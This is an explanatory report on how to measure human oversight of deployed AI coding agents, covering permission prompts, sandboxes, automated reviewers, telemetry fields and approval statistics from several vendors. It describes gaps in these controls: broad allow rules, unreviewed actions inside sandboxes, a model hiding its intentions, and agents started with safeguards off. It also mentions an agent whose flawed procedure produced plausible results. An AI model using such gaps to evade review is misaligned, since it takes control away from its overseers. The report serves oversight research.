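# Measuring human oversight per agent action in deployed AI systems

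## What human oversight of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out tasks as well as writing text. It can run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages, often dozens of times for a single request. Human oversight is what people do to keep its actions in line with what they wanted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour.

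In the simplest form of oversight, a person approves every step an agent takes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of action. It recommends human decisions at selected points instead, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. Operators who do this need to know how much human attention remains for a given amount of agent activity, and what a change in that amount means.

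### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for acting, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. The model inside an agent only produces text, and an ordinary program around it runs the tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code, calls this program the harness in *How Claude Code works*. When the model's output contains a request to run a tool (a tool call), the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another output, and the loop repeats until an output contains no tool call.

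In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, one human request leads to five tool calls. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file of code. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. On the first pass through the loop, the model requests a command that runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it opens the code file and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It then reports the fix.

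The whole stretch, from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, is one turn, and a connected series of turns between one user and one agent is a session. (Anthropic's developer documentation uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, so two figures "per turn" may count different things.)

The programmer could have stepped in at almost any point. Before typing the request, they could have written standing instructions or listed commands the agent may never run. They could have asked for a plan first. The harness could have held the test command and the edit until the programmer approved each one. Opening the two files would normally need no permission, since reading changes nothing. While the tests ran, the programmer could have pressed a key to stop everything, or typed a correction for the model to read once the running tool calls ended.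 If there had been two reasonable fixes, the agent might have stopped to ask which one they preferred. Afterwards, they could read the changed lines and, if they disliked them, restore the copy that Claude Code saves before each edit. Claude Code saves no such copy for changes to a remote database or a live website. It also writes every message, tool call and result to a file, so the programmer could read later what happened.

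### The forms oversight takes

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, most of them at one large technology company. They found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing what it produced. The sample is small and expert, so it is better evidence of what oversight can look like than of how common each kind is.

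Limits set in advance take the least human time per action of any form of oversight. One developer in the interviews kept updating a list of things the agent must never delete; another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the rest. A good limit takes a few minutes to set and then applies to every later action, so those minutes soon become a negligible part of the total when someone divides attention by activity. Planning together works similarly. Developers who broke a large task into small pieces had less to watch and less to fix afterwards.

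Approval before an action takes the form of a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed step. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot go on. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a request that arrives after an irreversible act is only a notification and gives the person no control. Prompts also delay work, which gives organisations a reason to use fewer of them. To reduce this delay, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. Another problem is approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as they answer repeated prompts.

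The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely supervised agents by watching and interrupting them. They glanced at the agent's running commentary, or noticed that a job was taking unusually long. Some found it hard to correct an agent mid-task, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Watching and interrupting seems more common among Claude Code users. Anthropic found that those with more experience let more actions run without individual approval and also interrupted more often, which it interprets as a change in how they supervise.

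The agent can also start the exchange by asking the user for clarification. The model generates these requests itself, whereas settings in the harness trigger permission prompts. The number of clarification requests therefore depends on how the developer trained the model as well as on what the user does.

The interviewed developers discussed reviewing the agent's results more than any other form of oversight, and how closely they reviewed them depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code destined for a large shared system, while another was happy to let the agent run unchecked on a throwaway prototype. But a correct result can come from a bad procedure. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The numbers fell within the accepted range, and the researchers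 discovered only by tracing the agent's steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group and that this fly's speeds happened to be near the average.

Tracing an agent's steps means reading long logs. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a quiz question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a raw record of 7,230 words. But logs are the only way to answer some questions. OpenAI (2026), which makes the coding agent Codex, points out that conventional security records show that a file changed or a program started, but investigators have to work out why. Its agent logs also include the user's request and the approval decisions.

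Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they also know what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. For example, a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Approvals and interruptions are acts of control and intervention. They are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether the person understood what was going on.

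### Permission modes and the sandbox

Most coding agents let the user choose how often to be asked for approval. This setting is called a permission mode, and products offer similar modes under different names.

The first option is for the agent to ask a person for approval each time it acts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's manual mode, in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Even in this mode, the agent can read files in the project folder without asking.

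A user who tires of approving each action can allow actions by rule. A rule might let the agent run the project's tests without asking, or edit any file in the project. Auto-approval means that an action runs without a prompt because a rule, a setting or an automated reviewer allowed it. Some rules are too broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found people inside OpenAI who had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do nearly anything, such a rule lets the agent do nearly anything without asking.

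Another option is to have a second AI model allow or block proposed actions in the person's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which fixed rules first allow harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project. The reviewer model judges the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and brings in the person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable reviewer for Codex, which answers requests that would otherwise go to a human but leaves the agent's boundaries unchanged. In current versions of Claude Code, the automated reviewer is on by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so people who never change the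 setting see far fewer prompts than they would in manual mode.

Finally, the user can skip all prompts, which Anthropic recommends only inside isolated machines. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action still block it when prompts are skipped, and a few dangerous deletions still trigger a question by default.

The sandbox is a separate, technical boundary that limits which files, networks and systems an agent's commands can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. On a user's own computer, the usual sandbox lets Codex write only in the project folder and temporary directories, and blocks network access. If a command needs more access, Codex must request permission to leave the sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox proceed without review by a person or a model, so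 it protects the rest of the computer but does not stop a bad edit within the project.

Because the approval setting and the sandbox are independent, sessions without prompts can carry very different levels of danger. A user can set Codex to read files without changing anything or asking for approval, or can remove the sandbox and turn off approvals in one command. Neither session produces any human decisions. Similarly, one Claude Code mode refuses every action that would have caused a prompt, while another lets nearly all of them run. A count of prompts can't distinguish these cases unless the mode and the sandbox are also recorded.

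### The oversight ratio

The general measure of how thinly people spread their attention over an agent's work is the oversight ratio:

oversight ratio = human attention ÷ agent activity

Roboticists were measuring human attention to machines before language-model agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", the time it can run alone, and proposed a measure of how much of the user's attention goes into instructing it. Someone who gives a robot one minute of instruction for every nine it then runs alone spends a tenth of the time on it, and could in principle run ten robots. Olsen and Goodrich wanted designers to lower the effort a robot requires without making it worse at its task. People who study oversight now worry when the same number falls, so the number alone does not show whether a fall is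 good or bad.

The choice of numerator also matters. In the invented log below, a developer works with a coding agent in manual mode on Monday and with an automated reviewer on Thursday. On Thursday, a rule still forces a prompt before any command that touches the customer database.

| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by the agent | 100 | 200 |
| Permission prompts the developer answered | 30 | 4 |
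| Minutes of the developer's attention | 12 | 24 |
| Times the developer stopped or redirected the agent | 1 | 3 |
| **Decisions per 100 tool calls** | 30 | 2 |
| **Minutes per 100 tool calls** | 12 | 12 |
| **Stops per 100 tool calls** | 1 | 1.5 |

On Monday the developer spent two minutes on prompts, about four seconds each, and ten minutes reading the finished change. On Thursday they spent six minutes on the agent's plan, five watching it work, one on the four database prompts and twelve reading the result. Per agent action, the number of decisions fell by more than nine-tenths, the minutes of oversight stayed the same, and the number of stops rose by half. A company that published only the number of decisions would appear to have nearly abandoned supervision, though this developer probably understood what the agent was doing better on Thursday.

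The denominator can mislead as well. If the agent repeats Thursday's job on Friday but splits it into 400 smaller tool calls, every ratio halves even though the developer behaves exactly as attentively as before. A figure therefore means little unless its author states the unit of activity.

Even a well-measured ratio describes only the oversight that people provide. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the use of AI to carry out AI research, compares this with the oversight that the work requires and calls the difference the oversight gap. More capable systems may need less checking because they make fewer errors, but they may also need more because they produce work faster than people can review it and make decisions where mistakes do more harm. A team that halves its attention per action widens the gap if the need for checking stays the same,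 but is safer than before by this measure if the need falls by three-quarters.

So the ratio of human oversight to agent actions may fall because of a well-built sandbox, a changed default, an agent that takes smaller steps, or people who have stopped reading what they approve. Interpreting a fall requires distinguishing these causes and identifying which ones indicate a higher risk of accidents or of people losing control of the agents they run.

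## Defining an agent action and recording who approved it

Someone calculating an oversight ratio can count the agent's activity in at least seven units, from a whole task down to a single operation inside a script. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to change how an online shop stores phone numbers, then asks it to update the existing customers to match. The agent reads files and searches the code 25 times, edits ten files and runs five commands. One command downloads a code package from the internet, and another runs a script that rewrites 600 customer records in the shop's live database, one by one. The agent works in a sandbox that blocks network access, so the developer answers two permission prompts, one for the download and one for the script. These two human decisions give very different oversight ratios depending on the unit used to count the agent's activity.

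| Unit | Number in this job | Human decisions per 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 | 200 |
| Session | 1 | 200 |
| Turn | 2 | 100 |
| Sandbox-boundary crossing | 2 | 100 |
| Tool call | 40 | 5 |
| Change to an outside system | 600 | 0.3 |
| Operation, including those inside scripts | 639 | 0.3 |

### What each unit leaves out

Tool calls are the easiest unit to count because the harness handles each one separately. But a script that rewrites 600 records counts as one tool call, and so does a command that prints today's date. Whoever approves the script makes one decision about 600 changes, often without seeing them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gave its automated reviewer tools for opening project files because a command like "python script.py" may be safe or unsafe depending on what the file contains. A person who sees only the command can't tell whether it is safe either.

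Counting the operations inside a script would help, but the harness typically has access only to the command it starts and the output it receives. The count would have to come from another source, such as the database's own log. It would also depend on programming style, since a single database instruction could have updated all 600 customers.

Reads distort the tool-call count in a different way. In the phone-number job, they make up 25 of the 40 calls, and none of them needed a prompt. If the agent had read 100 more files, decisions per call would have fallen by more than two-thirds. Reporting reads separately is better than dropping them, because opening a file of passwords can matter more than editing a web page.

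Subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work, can make the count too low or too high. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can start one without asking, even in manual mode. Counting only the main agent's calls gives one call where the subagent may have made fifty. In Anthropic's managed-agents service, adding up every log can count some subagent events twice, because they also appear in the main agent's event stream.

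Counting only the actions that cross the sandbox boundary excludes most routine activity. According to OpenAI, the Codex actions that need approval include commands that request wider permissions, blocked network requests, file edits outside the permitted folders and browser visits to a new website. The count omits everything the agent does inside the boundary, where Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act without the reviewer seeing it.

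Counting changes to outside systems comes closer to measuring what people worry about, but it misses leaks. A web request that sends a customer's address to a stranger may change nothing on the receiving system. Such changes are also hard for the developer to verify. For example, Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered through its service were real or simulated.

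Turns and sessions are poor measures of how much an agent did, since either can contain one tool call or several hundred. Where they begin and end also depends on the product. In Claude Code, clearing the conversation starts a new session ID and resuming an old session keeps the existing one, so a day's work may appear as one session or ten. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, the event for a submitted prompt also fires on turns that Claude Code starts by itself, so it is not a reliable count of human messages. Sessions are still useful for studying people. A later Anthropic study used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people to examine whether users without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

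Most managers would probably choose the task as the unit, because it is what the person wanted done. But a log rarely marks where one task ends and the next begins, so someone has to infer the boundary.

SyFI, a public University of Washington collection of 357,161 "agent steps" from Claude and Codex, uses a different unit. It defines a step as one call to the model. A model can request several tools in one output, so the programmer's request to fix failing tests, described earlier, counts as four steps but five tool calls.

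The tool call is the best unit to log, despite its faults, because an analyst can later group calls into turns and sessions but can't recover individual calls from a session total. Each call's record can also include what the call changed.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

A snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published in April 2026 shows how much these choices can change a real company's figures. It covers 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, with an automated reviewer in place. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 crossed the boundary and went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

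The human share is 0.03% when the three stops are divided by the 10,000 actions, 0.42% when divided by the 720 boundary crossings, and 43% when divided by the seven denials. The largest figure is more than 1,400 times the smallest.

All three shares are correct. The share per action measures how rarely the agent's work stopped for a person, and the share per crossing measures how rarely it did so when an action reached beyond the sandbox. The share per denial shows what the agent did after a refusal, but it is based on so few cases that one more stop would have raised it to 57%. None of the three measures how much the users watched or read afterwards.

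The choice of denominator also changes how strict the reviewer looks. It refused about 1% of the actions it reviewed, but OpenAI reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions, which matches the snapshot if the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox count as approvals. The sandbox settings allowed those actions in advance, so nobody approved them individually.

Manual mode would have interrupted the user at all 720 crossings, or 7.2% of actions, which is 240 times as often. OpenAI rounds the general reduction to about 200 times. The comparison is useful because the agent's activity is the same in both modes. Comparisons between companies are much weaker. OpenAI labels the snapshot illustrative and says the ratios depend on the use, environment and sandbox configuration.

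The human share per crossing depends on how the sandbox is configured. Suppose an administrator allows the agent to write to a neighbouring folder, which eliminates half of the 720 crossings. If the same three stops remain, the human share per crossing doubles to 0.83% even though people are paying no more attention, while the share per action stays at 0.03%. OpenAI recommends narrow changes of this kind to reduce the number of reviews, so a boundary-based figure should be reported with the sandbox settings.

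### How Anthropic sampled its customers' agents

The data available to companies that sell models often limits which unit they can count. Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy drew on two sources. The first was its API, through which outside programs send requests to Claude. Thousands of customers build agents on it, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link their requests into sessions. It therefore sampled 998,481 individual tool calls at random and had Claude classify each one, using the instructions and conversation that came with it. This sample covers many kinds of work but doesn't show how actions fit together. The second source was Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where it could follow whole sessions and see when the agent stopped and when people interrupted, though the work was overwhelmingly software.

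Sampling by tool call gives long workflows more weight than sampling by job. For example, a system might handle 90 customer enquiries, each with two tool calls and a person taking part, and 10 coding jobs, each with 200 calls and nobody taking part. The coding jobs would be 10% of the jobs but produce 2,000 of the 2,180 calls, or 92%. A person would therefore be involved in about 8% of randomly sampled calls, compared with 90% of randomly sampled jobs.

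A job that makes *n* tool calls is *n* times as likely to supply any given call in the sample as a job that makes one. An analyst who knew *n* could correct for this by weighting each sampled call by 1/*n*. But finding *n* requires linking calls into sessions, which Anthropic can't do for API traffic. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled calls, but its share of all agent deployments may well be smaller.

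This matters less for an oversight ratio than it might seem, because sampling actions is the right way to estimate what share of agent actions had a person involved. The result is not a share of customers or deployments.

The study found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels marking no human involvement were nearly always right, but those marking human involvement were sometimes wrong. Many transcripts contain text written by a human even though no human is steering the agent, for instance when the agent moderates users' messages. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because correcting such errors can only lower them.

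The bound applies only to what Claude could infer from each call's context. The 73% excludes any customer staff who check the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic never sees. It also includes calls where a person took part in the conversation without approving that particular action. The study's separate figure of 80%, for calls with at least one safeguard, is an even poorer measure of human attention, because restricted permissions count as a safeguard and don't require anyone to be present.

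Labelling errors could also affect comparisons. Anthropic reports human involvement in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks and 67% on high-complexity ones. If jobs like message moderation fall mostly in the simple group, Claude will have wrongly labelled more calls in that group as involving a human, and the true gap is narrower. Anthropic's explanations, that approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks and that experienced users grant more independence, may still account for most of the gap.

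### What products ask people to approve

Approvals vary, as actions do. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, using public documentation up to April 2026. Fifteen could pause a running agent for a person's approval, but what they submitted for approval varied widely.

The general-purpose agent Manus prompted users to approve individual commands, as did Claude Code in manual mode, then its default. ChatGPT prompted users for approval before each call to an outside service, and Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so when the agent needed wider access. The coding agent Devin prompted users to approve a plan and later to review the finished change. GitHub's Copilot CLI let users grant permission once for a whole session.

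The phone-number job would therefore produce up to 15 prompts if the product required approval for every edit and command, two if it required approval at the sandbox boundary, two if it used a plan and a final review, and one if it used a session-wide grant. That one approval would cover 40 tool calls. Comparing approval counts across these products would give almost no information about how closely people supervised them.

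The products also differed in which answers they accepted, and some took only yes or no. Many let the user save the answer for later, and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also let the user edit the proposed action before it ran. An edit is good evidence that the person read the proposal, and a log that stores it as a plain "yes" loses that evidence.

Wang and colleagues also compared what people saw when deciding whether to approve an action. ChatGPT and Manus gave almost no context by default. Claude Code showed the raw command, which programmers can often judge but most other people can't, and for file edits it showed the changed lines. Prompts about edits and plans showed the most detail, while the far more common prompts about single commands showed the least. It would help to store the text the person saw along with their answer.

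One researcher coded four-fifths of the material and a second spot-checked it, but both could have missed undocumented features. Products have also changed since the review, which found none that automatically checked actions against the user's intent. The Codex reviewer released in late April considers intent, and Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions with an automated reviewer. A log designed to record people clicking "allow" would miss most of the decisions in such sessions.

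### A log that shows who decided

A reader could calculate most measures of approval from the following record. The last two columns compare it with telemetry, the activity records that Claude Code and Codex can send to a company's monitoring system.

| Field | What to record | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, call ID, full command | Tool and ID; command only with detailed logging on | Tool, ID and arguments |
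| Target | File, database, account or address | Within the detailed command data | Within the arguments |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo, costly to undo, permanent or unknown | No documented field | No documented field |
| Decider | Person, saved rule, automated reviewer or nobody | Four values for people, one for hooks, one for everything automatic | User, configuration or automated reviewer |
| Prompt shown | Time | Start of the waiting period, in optional traces | No documented field |
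| Prompt answered | Time | End of the waiting period | Time of the decision event |
| Outcome | Allowed, refused, dismissed or timed out; then success or failure | Decision and result events | Decision and result events |
| Parent agent | ID of the agent that started this one | Nesting in optional traces | Count of agents started, by role |

For the database script, the record would include the command, the customer database and its 600 records, and whether a backup existed. It would also show that a person decided, that the prompt appeared at 14:02:10 and the answer came at 14:02:14, that the script succeeded, and that no other agent had started this agent.

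"Nobody" is the right entry when an action ran only because nothing blocked it, as with the 9,280 actions inside OpenAI's sandbox. A saved rule needs a separate entry because a person once made a choice, and an auditor can ask when they made it and how much it covers.

Claude Code's telemetry does not separate these cases. Anthropic documents a single source value, "config", for anything Claude Code decides without a prompt, whether the reason is a saved rule, company policy, the permission mode or that the tool is harmless. The automated reviewer has no value of its own, and its approvals presumably count as "config" because they follow from the permission mode. An analyst can narrow down the reason with another event, which records each change of permission mode and what triggered it.

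Codex records more clearly who approved an action. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) describes a March 2026 change to its code that gave the automated reviewer's approvals their own label. The May copy of OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* still mentions only configuration and user as approval sources, so anyone relying on the guide should check what their version of Codex sends. Codex also attaches the sandbox and approval settings to its events.

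Even labels that seem to identify a person can mislead. When a user chooses "don't ask again" in an interactive Claude Code session, Claude Code records one human approval and labels later actions under that rule "config". Anthropic explains that when a program runs Claude Code without the interactive screen, the later actions keep the human label. One click can then look like hundreds of human decisions. Claude Code's label for a temporary approval also covers both a single "yes" and permission to edit or read files for the rest of the session. Codex records session-wide approvals separately.

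Software updates can create false trends in approval records. Until version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded a permission request that failed for technical reasons as a refusal by the user. It now records such failures as "config". A company that upgraded might see fewer recorded human refusals and wrongly conclude that its staff had become less careful.

An action can also have several decisions. When the Codex reviewer denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again. OpenAI reports reviewer timeouts separately from denials. The simplest record gives each decision its own row and links the rows by call ID.

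Records most often lack the time when the approval prompt appeared. Claude Code measures how long each call waits for a permission decision, but only in its traces, a beta feature that is off by default. The telemetry that companies can collect from either product is also off by default. In a May 2026 request, *Expose agent approval waiting state via hooks / CLI events*, a Cursor user pointed out that the screen shows when an agent is waiting for approval but no event reports it.

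Without that time, analysts have to guess how long commands waited for approval. SyFI took the total duration of Codex's shell commands, 162.2 hours, and subtracted the 53.6 hours spent running them. The remainder, almost 109 hours, includes startup and scheduling delays as well as any waiting for approval, so SyFI treats it as an upper limit. Nine in ten of the gaps for individual commands lasted 0.31 seconds or less, too short for anyone to read a command and answer, so any real human decisions must be in the longest tenth.

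The same kind of record works outside programming. Anthropic exports an identical decision event, with the same six sources, from Claude Cowork.

### Checking labels that a model assigned

Neither product records reversibility, so with millions of actions, a model will usually have to judge it. A model will usually have to judge human involvement too when the log comes from customers' agents. Analysts should compare a sample of the model's labels with human judgments before using them.

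The checkers should draw actions at random from each label, read them in full and decide without seeing the model's answer. Ideally two people judge each one, because a model can't be expected to match a definition on which they disagree. For human involvement, the true share is then:

true share = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is the share of actions the model labelled as involving a person, *a* is the fraction of those labels that the checkers confirmed, and *b* is the fraction of "no person" labels that were wrong.

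For illustration, if *q* is Anthropic's 73% and checkers read 200 actions with each label, they might confirm 170 of the "person" labels, so *a* is 85%, and find no errors among the "no person" labels, so *b* is about zero. The corrected share would then be 62%, and sampling error in the "person" labels would give a margin of about four points either way. The true value of *b* may not be zero, but it is unlikely to exceed 1.5%, which would add less than half a point to the corrected share.

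Rare labels are much harder to check. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of API tool calls appeared irreversible, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about eight. Sampling more calls with that label shows how many are false alarms. But the more serious errors, irreversible actions that the model labeled reversible, are among the other 99.2%. If one in every 200 actions labeled reversible were irreversible, they would add about 0.5 percentage points to the true rate, more than half of the original 0.8%. To rule out an error rate that high, checkers would have to read about 600 actions labeled reversible and find no mistakes.

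The sample should also come from the traffic that the final figure covers. Privacy rules kept Anthropic from reading its customers' data, so it validated its labels against internal data where it could. A model that correctly labels a software company's own coding sessions may do worse on a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Evaluators should also check the labels again whenever the model or its instructions change.

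## Calculating approval, auto-approval and permission-skipping rates

A log that records who or what allowed each action is enough to calculate four rates:

prompts per action = permission prompts shown ÷ actions the agent attempted

approval rate = prompts people accepted ÷ prompts people answered

decider share = actions that one kind of decider allowed ÷ actions that ran

permission-skipping rate = sessions started with prompts off ÷ all sessions

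The decider shares for people, rules, automated reviewers and nobody add up to 100%. The auto-approval rate is the sum of the shares for rules and automated reviewers. To find the share of the agent's attempted actions that people approved, an analyst has to multiply the approval rate by prompts per action.

### Kiro before and after an automated reviewer

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) gives enough figures to estimate several of these rates for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In one week of interactive command-line sessions, 15.8% of tool calls triggered a permission prompt, and people accepted 97.1% of those prompts. Per 1,000 tool calls, that is 158 prompts, of which people accepted about 153 and refused about 5. The other 842 calls produced no prompt. People therefore approved about 15% of all tool calls, even though they accepted nearly every prompt they saw.

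In the same week, 13.4% of sessions started in a mode that lets every tool run without an approval prompt. The true share of sessions without prompts was probably higher, because users can also turn this mode on partway through a session, and Giri and Raina report that many did so after enough prompts.

These sessions also affect the first figure. If the 15.8% is an average over all sessions, and the sessions that started without prompts made 13.4% of the tool calls, then Kiro asked before 18.2% of calls in the remaining sessions. But people may turn prompts off more often for long jobs. If the sessions without prompts made half of all calls, the rate in the others would be 31.6%. Publishing permission skipping as a share of actions as well as of sessions would help.

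Kiro's new automated reviewer checks any action that the user's rules don't cover, then allows it, blocks it, or asks the user if it can't decide. In a week of use inside Amazon, rules handled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled about 30%. The reviewer allowed roughly 97% of its share without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user, and blocked under 1%. It therefore sent users about 6 of every 1,000 actions overall.

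The difference between 158 and 6 prompts per 1,000 can't be attributed to the reviewer alone, because the two samples cover different users. The 158 comes from Kiro's command-line sessions in general, and the 6 comes from Amazon employees who had been trying the new feature for two weeks and may have written more rules. The 6 may also be too low. Kiro applies users' rules before the reviewer, including "always ask" rules, so prompts from those rules would fall within the 70% that never reached the reviewer.

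### Claude Code's approvals and settings

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic infers that many people click through prompts by reflex. The gap is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because an attentive person would also approve 98% of commands if 98% were harmless. A plan contains many more choices than a command, and a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. The plan rejection rate does suggest that users push back when they have something substantial to judge. To measure attention to prompts more directly, Anthropic showed paid testers a dangerous command and recorded whether they approved it.

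In March 2026, Anthropic had given the approval rate as 93%. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes that figure to telemetry, but the company has not published the sample, period or prompt types behind either number. If the two were comparable, refusals would have fallen from 7 to 3 in every 100 prompts. This could be because users became less attentive or because newer models proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users may also have changed, since the automated reviewer launched in March and the people who disliked prompts most had a reason to switch to it. The figures are better read as two separate measurements than as a trend.

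Settings show how many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands (typed commands run by a program called a shell) run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether those percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. About 48% of active users allow practically anything if the percentages refer to all active users, which would be almost everyone who made a rule, and about 24% do if they refer only to users with a rule.

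The security company UpGuard (2026) found similar rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python command and 22.2% allowed the command that deletes files. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. Developers normally keep such files private, so the sample may overrepresent careless users. The percentages are also shares of files rather than people, and one person may have a file for each project.

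The 49.5% was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. Some of that growth would happen even if nobody became less careful, because a saved rule stays in force until someone removes it. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure has the same problem, and a person who once stopped Claude Code from asking about a project's tests counts the same as one who turns off every prompt every day.

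In the figure closest to current behaviour, 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. That is nearly twice Kiro's 13.4%, but it doesn't show how many of those sessions ran inside an isolated machine, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable. All these figures predate the change that made the automated reviewer Claude Code's default.

### How a saved rule changes the approval rate

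An approval rate counts each "yes" once, whether it covers a single command or thousands. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, it can offer "Yes, and don't ask again" alongside a plain "Yes". According to Anthropic, the first option saves a rule for all future sessions in that code repository. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a user can save an approval for one exact command, every command that starts the same way, or all terminal commands. The approval can last for the session, the project or indefinitely.

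Suppose a developer's agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a week. The developer answers 200 approval prompts, 150 of them for Python commands, and refuses six of the other 50. The developer then saves a rule that allows any Python command, and the agent does the same work the following week.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts answered | 200 | 50 |
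| Prompts refused | 6 | 6 |
| **Approval rate** | 97% | 88% |
| **Share of completed calls that a person approved** | 19.5% | 4.4% |

The developer's refusal rate appears to quadruple only because the 150 easy approvals no longer reach them. They now see a quarter as many actions. The change is visible in the decider shares, where the person's share falls from 19.5% to 4.4% and the share allowed by the new rule rises from zero to about 15%.

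The rule could also let through actions that the developer used to refuse. If two of the six refusals were file deletions, the agent could delete the same files from a Python script without asking. The developer would then refuse 4 of 48 prompts, an approval rate of about 92%. The developer's review would still look more careful than it did at the original 97%, although two unwanted deletions had gone ahead.

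Real rules can be even broader. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes users who had allowed an entire shell. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file at OpenAI that always allowed a command for starting another Codex agent with its safeguards off. With the OpenAI rule, one auto-approved tool call could lead to a session that nobody supervises.

The effect of a broad rule also depends on the permission mode. Claude Code ignores many of the broadest rules while its automated reviewer is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. An analyst who counts rules in settings files therefore needs to know which mode each session used.

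Rules can raise the approval rate as well as lower it, because a rule that forbids an action removes a prompt the person would have refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote rules for an agent and others only answered its prompts. The rule-writers approved 67% of prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, and the others approved 40%. But the rule-writers saw prompts only for actions that their rules had marked "ask", so the difference doesn't show that writing rules made people more permissive when they answered.

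The share of all overreaching actions blocked by either a rule or a person avoids this problem. In the study's initial randomised sample, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who only answered prompts. That sample included only 16 rule-writers, and the margin of error was about 15 points either way.

### Cursor's figures

Cursor's *Run Modes* says that in Auto-review mode, tool calls on the user's list of allowed actions run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and an automated reviewer judges everything else. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it sees. The agent can then look for a safer approach, and the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

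The 4% can't be converted into blocks per 1,000 actions, because Gomes and McPeak say only that the reviewer sees a "small share" of actions. The 7% can't be converted into interruptions per 1,000 actions without knowing how long the chats are. If each action has the same chance *p* of causing an interruption, then in a chat with *n* actions:

chance of at least one interruption = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

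If 7% of chats include an interruption, that implies about 7 interruptions per 1,000 actions when chats average 10 actions, and about 0.7 when they average 100. The per-chat rate can therefore rise just because people give agents longer jobs.

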